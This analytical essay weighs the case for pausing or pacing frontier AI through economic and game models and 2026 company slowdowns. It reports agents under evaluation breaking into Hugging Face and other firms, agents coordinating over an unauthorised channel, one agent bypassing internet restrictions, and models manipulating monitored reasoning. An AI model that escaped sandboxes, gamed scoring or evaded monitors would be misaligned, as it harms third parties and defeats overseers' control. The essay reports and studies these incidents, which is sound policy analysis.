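Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could matter. Safety researchers would keep working, international relations might improve, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, she only guesses that efforts to slow AI in the near term are a good idea, and says she "could go either way".

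### Whether people would use the time well

One objection to a pause is that it would only postpone the danger, because nobody would know what to do during it. This was fair when applied to a six-month pause in 2023. Dalrymple and colleagues had not yet published their plan for guaranteed safety, and DeepMind would not publish its paper on CaMeL for another two years. Researchers could have tested GPT-4 more thoroughly, but they could hardly have produced and checked an alternative design in that time.

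Researchers could do more with a pause now than they could have in 2023. LawZero could train a Predictor from scratch on records of who said what. Others could try selective gradient masking on a model hundreds of times larger, or write safety cases and have outsiders look for flaws in them. Most of these projects would take longer than six months. Some also need a lot of computing power, so a pause that banned every big training run might stop the experiments it was meant to allow.

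A related worry is that governments would write bad rules. Grace replies that people don't need to understand a technology well to slow it down, since even badly aimed rules tend to cause delay. That may be true, but a rule that slows everything also slows safety research. If it cuts capability growth from 10 points a year to 5 and safeguard growth from 6 to 3, the gap still widens, though by 2 points a year instead of 4.

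### Overhang

A pause in training can leave an overhang, because factories may go on making chips and researchers may go on having ideas.

Suppose the computing power available for one training run grows fivefold a year. After a six-month pause, the next model could use about 2.2 times as much as was available when the pause began, which is less than an ordinary year's growth. After a two-year pause, it could use 25 times as much. Without the pause, people would probably have seen a model trained with five times the original computing power first and had a year to discover its faults.

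If chips and ideas accumulate at the usual rate during a two-year pause, the jump afterward brings the best model to about the level it would have reached anyway. People lose experience with the models in between, which matters most if dangers first appear in a mild form, but they gain two more years to study the older models and prepare.

The overhang may also be smaller than calculated above. Companies buy chips partly because they expect to sell better models, so a long pause would probably reduce their orders. Governments could also limit how quickly developers use up the overhang. If they let training compute grow tenfold a year after a two-year pause, while the available computing power continued to grow fivefold a year, developers would need about 4.6 years to use it up. But a company with idle chips would have a strong incentive to break the limit. Overhang is therefore a weak objection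 to the pause FLI proposed, but a serious one to a long pause that doesn't restrict chips or algorithms.

Grace mentions a different argument for speed. If safety research is more productive when AI is more advanced, and developers can delay for only a limited total time, they should save that time for later. This is an objection to the timing of the 2023 letter, but not to pausing in general.

### When careful developers fall behind

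If only the careful developers pause, less careful ones may overtake them. FLI responded to this concern by proposing a pause that included every key developer. It suspected that the companies wanted to stop but felt unable to do so alone, in which case a joint commitment would remove the pressure to continue.

Grace uses simple games to show that the incentive to race depends on how dangerous the technology is. Two players each have property worth 10 units and can build a powerful AI system for 1 unit. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that both lose everything. A player who builds alone can therefore expect

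10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*.

If neither player builds, both get 0, so building alone is attractive only when *p* is below 45%. If the other player is going to build anyway, building has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p* and holding back has a payoff of −10, so building is better as long as *p* is below 90%.

When *p* is below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race, and when it is above 90%, neither player should build. Between these values, each player should do whatever the other does. Grace works through the case of *p* = 50%, where both players should hold back if they can trust each other and build if they can't.

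In the survey Grace cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 5% and 10%. That would make the game an arms race, but as Grace says, the payoffs are invented. Suppose each player loses 100 units in a catastrophe instead of 10, because it also destroys their future. Building alone is then worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8%, while the 90% limit stays the same. With those payoffs, people should cooperate across much of the range of risk they disagree about, if they can check on each other.

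The game leaves out safety research, which can also help a rival. Grace built another model in which one developer works only on capabilities and benefits from half of the other's safety work. Even with a 7% chance that an unsafe system causes doom, the other developer did best by putting all its effort into safety, although this meant losing the race. The result depends on the rival using the research, and a company facing a higher safety tax may decide not to use it.

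### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should rely mainly on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect restrictions on who can build powerful AI to concentrate power in a few organisations, and eventually to fail as the technology gets cheaper. They prefer to strengthen defences outside the model. An email filter, for example, stops a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

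The argument for resilience is strong when people can recover from the first attacks and learn from them. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can survive an attack from any model, including one that its government failed to restrict. A long pause could weaken resilience, because people would get less practice dealing with moderately capable systems.

But building defences takes time. If hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software, and models that can exploit it will be widely available in six, a six-month delay lets the hospitals finish. Resilience also can't help after a disaster from which nobody recovers. The disagreement therefore depends on how likely such disasters are, and whether warnings will come early enough for society to adapt. A government that is unsure could strengthen hospitals now and keep the ability to delay the most dangerous systems.

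### How much AI is worth the risk

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a small model to compare the benefits and the danger. He asks how long society should run an AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone.

Let *g* be the growth in income from each year of running the AI and *d* the yearly risk of extinction. Let *u* be the current value of a year of life, measured in years of income. In the United States, economists commonly value a year of life at about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so Jones sets *u* at 6. He starts with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's well-being. If society runs the AI for *T* years, expected well-being is proportional to

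e^(−*dT*) × (*u* + *gT*).

The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the value of life for the survivors. Another year of AI adds *g* to the value of life, but puts the whole of *u* + *gT* at risk with probability *d*. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = 1/*d* − *u*/*g*.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the formula gives 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, income rises 55-fold, and humanity has a 67% chance of surviving. With a yearly risk of 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60 = −10, so society should never start. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures, and that he wants to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

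In this version of the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors keep the same income forever. *T* measures how intensively society uses AI, so the 40 years are not a forecast. The model does not include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

In the model, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises expected well-being from 6 to 6.70. Running it for 20 years raises expected well-being to 6.55, so society could get 78% of the gain with an extinction risk of 18% instead of 33%. Someone even slightly more averse to extinction than the model assumes would stop much earlier.

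The result changes sharply if extra income matters less to people who are already rich. Economists measure how quickly the value of extra income falls with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When *γ* is 2, well-being has an upper limit. With Jones's figures, life is worth 6 units today and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, which makes people 57% richer and carries a total risk of 4%. When *γ* is 3, it should run the AI for 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

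Longer lives change the result again, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra income does. In a second model, AI brings a one-time risk of extinction at the start, followed by 10% growth. With *γ* at 2, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29%. Infinite wealth without longer lives raises the limit only to 7.1%.

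These limits treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people find extinction worse, and that this could make them more cautious.

### What a safer design does to the answer

Jones does not discuss particular designs, but his formula can be used to estimate what a safer one could be worth. If a design halved the yearly risk from 2% to 1% without reducing growth, then with logarithmic utility the best choice would change from never using AI to using it for 40 years. The table also applies the same formulas to a yearly risk of 0.5%, which Jones did not try.

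| Yearly risk | Years of use, logarithmic utility | Total risk | Years of use, *γ* = 2 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |

Each improvement in the design makes society better off by the model's standard, but it also increases the total risk society takes, because people use the safer AI for much longer. A safer design might therefore not be enough for someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction, unless use is also limited. The 140 years of growth would also make people more than a million times richer, which is a good reason not to rely on logarithmic utility at that level of wealth.

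The formula also limits the safety tax. Starting the AI is worthwhile only if *g*/*d* exceeds *u*, so at a yearly risk of 1%, growth must exceed 6%. A design that halves the risk from 2% to 1% is worth using if it gives up less than 40% of the original growth, and this limit is the same for all three values of *γ*. If it gives up half of the growth, the best choice is again never to start the AI.

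Waiting for a safe design can be better than either using AI now or never using it. Jones says it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk any further, and then apply his calculation. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends the model to include pauses. Its original code missed some of the best solutions, and a correction in August 2025 revealed more cases in which society should pause.

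### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the strongest recent argument that delay is harmful. It compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition. An operation could kill the patient at once, but the patient will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

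In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

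In a second model, people can wait while safety improves. Each year they wait, 2.5% of those still alive die of ordinary causes and miss the benefits. Roughly, people should keep waiting while another year would lower the risk of disaster by more than it lowers their chance of living to see the launch. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
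|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate rate, because people gain little by waiting if it improves very slowly and don't have to wait long if it improves very fast.

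The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also much better than life now, the best launch date is earlier. Even when Bostrom includes some aversion to risk, the best choice can be to launch with a high chance of disaster. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, it is to wait 8.4 years and launch at a risk of about 21%.

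He then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Once a system with general intelligence exists, researchers can study it directly before anyone deploys it widely. In his example, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years. The first 1.3 years would cut the risk by almost half, while the next five would cut what remained by less than a quarter. Many of the best pauses in this model therefore last about 1.3 years or less. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely.

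If he is right, FLI asked for a pause at the wrong time. But he assumed the rates, and in choosing them he also assumed that researchers can safely study the finished system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any general release of the model. If much of the danger comes from systems that are still being tested, part of the pause has to come before the last step in capability.

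### Whose lives count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now. He emphasises in a note on the online version that he left out important factors, including the interests of future generations, and that his planned analysis of those might never appear. In 2003 he had argued that, for the sake of future people, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction.

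The best time to launch can depend on whether the aim is to benefit people alive today or to ensure that humanity survives. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, then under Bostrom's formula, launching at once is best for people alive today, because a year's wait lowers the risk by only about one percentage point while 2.5% of them die. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other dangers such as nuclear war carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, it is best to wait about 22 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%.

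Even people alive today have different interests, because someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait than a healthy child. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since they have less to lose. But they would also die in a disaster, and nobody has asked them whether they accept a 20% risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He makes the same criticism of Amodei, who has since endorsed pacing. Häggström, who is 58, objects for his own sake as well as for future generations, because he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises the paper more sympathetically, as a case for going ahead because superintelligence could save and extend lives. Both readings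 go further than Bostrom, who says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

The strongest reason to doubt the result is that it depends heavily on medicine. One version of the paper calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while the online version calls this plausible. "Plausible" is the better word because nobody knows whether superintelligence would reverse ageing or how quickly any treatment would reach everyone.

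Narrower AI might also provide some of the same benefits. Grace suggests that systems built for medical research could help people live longer without the dangers of a general agent. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait for superintelligence, perhaps 50 years if people became confident that it would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Drexler's bounded services for drug design could therefore make a pause less harmful, even if they never replaced a frontier model.

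### How a pause could go wrong

For his dates, Bostrom assumes that someone can choose when superintelligence arrives. In practice, a pause could move development to less careful countries or into secret military projects. It could also become permanent by accident, because each year's decision-makers might prefer to wait one more year. Bostrom adds that if people call for a pause and no disaster follows, they may find it harder to get others to listen later. FLI collected more signatures in 2025 than in 2023, which suggests that its 2023 letter did not discourage supporters. The increase is little evidence of whether the letter made others more sceptical.

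Bostrom sees fewer of these problems if the leading developer uses up its lead by stopping before the most dangerous step, taking extra precautions and resuming when a rival catches up. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically. But in early 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. A company with a three-month lead that wanted to pause for 1.3 years would have to persuade its rivals to stop for roughly the last year.

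## Company slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged to hold back models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards, and to pause if the safeguards fell behind, whether or not its rivals agreed. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei hoped the pledge would push competitors to make similar ones and that governments would eventually turn them into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

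Anthropic had delayed a release before, in the summer of 2022, when it finished training its first Claude model and held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and the race that Amodei had wanted to avoid began anyway.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to Bostrom's idea of using a lead to allow more caution. But the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new condition lets Anthropic continue in most of the situations where the old promise would have required it to stop.

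### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and announced this the next day.

In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, according to the summary in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

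The agents did keep to one limit by not trying to trick people into helping them, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He sees this as an example of how training can work in the situations it covers but fail in new ones.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists cases similar to OpenAI's at Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A Meta model also hacked another company during testing.

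### What the companies stopped

The older safety policies dealt mainly with the release of finished models, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September statement reported in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said the industry now had to focus on developing and evaluating models safely. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during an evaluation, so a promise about releases would not have prevented it. Most of the slowdowns that followed applied to work inside the companies.

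| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
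| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had further safeguards |
| 28 September (press report) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

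OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to work on securing its systems. The August delays were short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after the large run restarted.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to an agent in a training run that got around the restrictions on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

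Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI more than pausing training for two weeks, because the company gave up the income from a model it had already built.

Anthropic described its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

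### Why Amodei wants time now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no worse aligned than the ones involved, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

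In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it for alignment.

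This is a good argument about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also asked for regulators, independent audits and tracking of computing power. Governments did not need capable agents to start on those. If they had used the time to set up an inspection system, for example, Amodei would have less need to propose one now.

Amodei's argument could also justify waiting again. If researchers learn more from today's models than they did from GPT-4, they will probably learn still more from next year's. His answer depends on how dangerous he thinks the next generation could be. If it might do irreversible harm, researchers have to study the present one while they can.

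Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and industry would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said the steps didn't have to come in strict order. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced, but said this did not mean stopping it.

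Before the essay appeared, employees had asked the American government, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, so someone could sign without believing it was time to use them.

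### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, because testing a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it or whether staff followed their own rules. The team would check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the model. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

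Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. These early results show why such access is useful, since no test of a released model could have shown how much of the increase came from AI.

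Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes that the companies are doing good things but have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who cannot see a company's most valuable methods may be unable to judge whether the company is holding them back.

On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomes it as a step in the same direction as his own proposal but wants a law.

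### The November proposals

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build AI safely. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last part would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities had passed a threshold and its safeguards had not kept up.

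He also announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights against theft. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gaps between American companies are usually much smaller.

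If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year, it would have to make no progress for half of every year to return to its earlier pace. The six-week delay is about a ninth of a year.

The speed limit is meant to apply once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has begun experimenting with a 14-day wait, during which a new frontier model may still help with alignment, security and other safety research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report on the reaction to the essay, Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from accelerating out of control.

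### How a waiting period slows acceleration

An idealised example, which comes from neither Amodei nor his critics, shows why a short wait could matter. Suppose the first generation of models takes 6 months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, because better models do the research faster. The total time is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months,

however many generations there are. The tenth takes less than nine hours, so nobody could study it before it built the eleventh.

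Now suppose a company must wait *w* months after each generation before using it for research. The time until generation *n* is available for research is

12(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *wn*.

With a 3-month wait, ten generations take about 12 + 30 = 42 months.

| Generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6.5 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| Third | 10.5 months | 11.9 months | 16.5 months | 19.5 months |
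| Fifth | 11.6 months | 14 months | 21.6 months | 26.6 months |
| Tenth | 12 months | 16.7 months | 32 months | 42 months |

A 90-day wait makes the first generation take 50% longer, but by the tenth it accounts for nearly all of the time between generations. The wait prevents a runaway series of ever-shorter generations by limiting them to about four a year. It does not limit how much more capable each generation is.

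Real companies would lose less time than the table shows. In the example, all work on the next generation stops during the wait, but researchers could carry on with the previous model. A company could also make many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly greater" capability. An agency enforcing the rule would have to add these up.

Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effects with a more detailed model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. In his model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Using Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout would delay them by about 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively. These estimates are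 the middle values of very wide ranges.

Under the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can begin with better methods. A 14-day restriction on how a company uses its new models can therefore slow progress more than a six-week delay to one training run, even though the restriction sounds milder.

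### Pachocki's limits on pretraining

Any rule about "significantly greater" capability needs a way to measure capability, as did the 2023 letter's threshold of "more powerful than GPT-4". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposes a measure based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

To predict the next piece of text, called a token, a model gives a probability to every possible one. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

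−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

Lower scores are better. A model that gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50% would score 0.92, about the same as GPT-4 on OpenAI's test. That test uses a fixed sample of the company's own code that was not in the models' training data.

The scores and abilities below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The second column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

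| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

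Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He thinks AI could help produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that progress in monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it" (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). One such achievement could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

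He had explained in September why a successor is needed. Models are doing more without writing out their reasoning, as Astra does. They also increasingly mix their written reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

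The measure has weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that point a small improvement could mean a large gain in intelligence. The score also leaves out everything developers add after pretraining.

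The last problem is serious because OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Most of the progress in that period came from further training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki does want to combine perplexity with other measurements, and this history suggests that a limit would have to rely heavily on those.

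Companies now want their base models to predict well, but a limit would give them a reason to make a model look weaker on the official test, for example by training it on less of the kind of text the test contains. Evaluators would need to choose the test themselves and keep it private.

Some comparisons are possible. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for one of its base models, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But Microsoft divides text into tokens as OpenAI does and had access to OpenAI's test data, unlike most rivals.

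### A limit on how far AI outgrows people

Altman and Brockman took up the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to keep building smarter AI, but also to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Competition and national security both push developers forward, and they treat human control as a necessary constraint on both.

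Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still oversee what models do. Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to build it.

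This goes further than Amodei's waiting period, which would let capabilities rise indefinitely if they rose slowly enough. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They rely on an agreement among developers, while Amodei would let government agencies decide. The two approaches could be combined, and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

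### Whether outsiders can check a slowdown

The blog Tech Trenches objects to Anthropic's delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to continue.

The blog accepts that Anthropic changed its plans. The company's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect its weights, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The filing presented the delay to investors as a business risk, but Amodei later presented it to the public as an example for the industry. According to Mowshowitz, the filing also said that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

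Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check from outside, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Staff might learn from the same experiment how to make a model more honest and how to make it better at long tasks. An embedded evaluator could look at records of which model ran which job, but would still need to judge what each job was for. The start of a large pretraining run is much easier to verify, since thousands of chips begin working on one task.

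Altman and Brockman say that pausing in September hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and that a company that slows down on its own cannot tell whether others are doing the same. OpenAI's perplexity scores come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company that wants its rivals to believe it is slowing down therefore has its own reason to let in outside evaluators.

### Rivals and incumbents

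Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses did not require Google to slow down, and it continued to release models. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept selling new models after their leaders called for a slower pace, as the Washington Post observed in a report cited by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases do not by themselves contradict Amodei's proposal to slow progress, since a company can release models it has already trained. But revenue from those models pays for the next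 ones, so the releases help keep the race going.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the law Amodei wants would favour large companies like Anthropic, which can afford the lawyers, would help write the rules and could then shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

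The waiting period seems unlikely to have this effect, because it applies only to companies that train frontier models. A start-up that builds products on existing models would never have to wait, and one that was catching up to the leaders would benefit whenever they had to wait. Audits and evaluators are more likely to have this effect. If they cost $20 million a year, they would add 0.2% to the costs of a company that spends $10 billion but 10% to those of one that spends $200 million. A law could reduce this problem by making the requirements depend on a model's capabilities, or by paying for the inspections from public funds. The concern about officials is harder to answer, though Amodei partly addresses it by asking for a defined administrative process for any decision to block a model.

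### Months or many years

Lifland thinks Amodei's proposals would help but are far too small. He and his colleagues do not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. They think making the risk very small would take many years. They want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the American government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would want the companies to resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

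Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks "very small", and that a year or two would help a lot. Several waits of 60 to 90 days might be enough if he is right, but would only delay a disaster if Lifland is. Neither can point to a successfully aligned system at that level of capability, so their confidence rests on different interpretations of much weaker models.

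The size of the American lead limits what either company can achieve without other countries. If each 90-day wait set American companies back a full three months, two waits would use up a six-month lead, and four would use up a 12-month lead. If research continued during the waits, they would use up less of the lead but also gain less time. A slowdown of many years therefore depends on an international agreement.

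Lifland would also limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, instead of requiring a convincing safety case at each threshold. He expects that, with present methods, deciding which models to block will involve disputed judgements. A limit on computing power avoids those judgements, although it could also slow safety research unless officials exempted that work.

### What the companies used the time for

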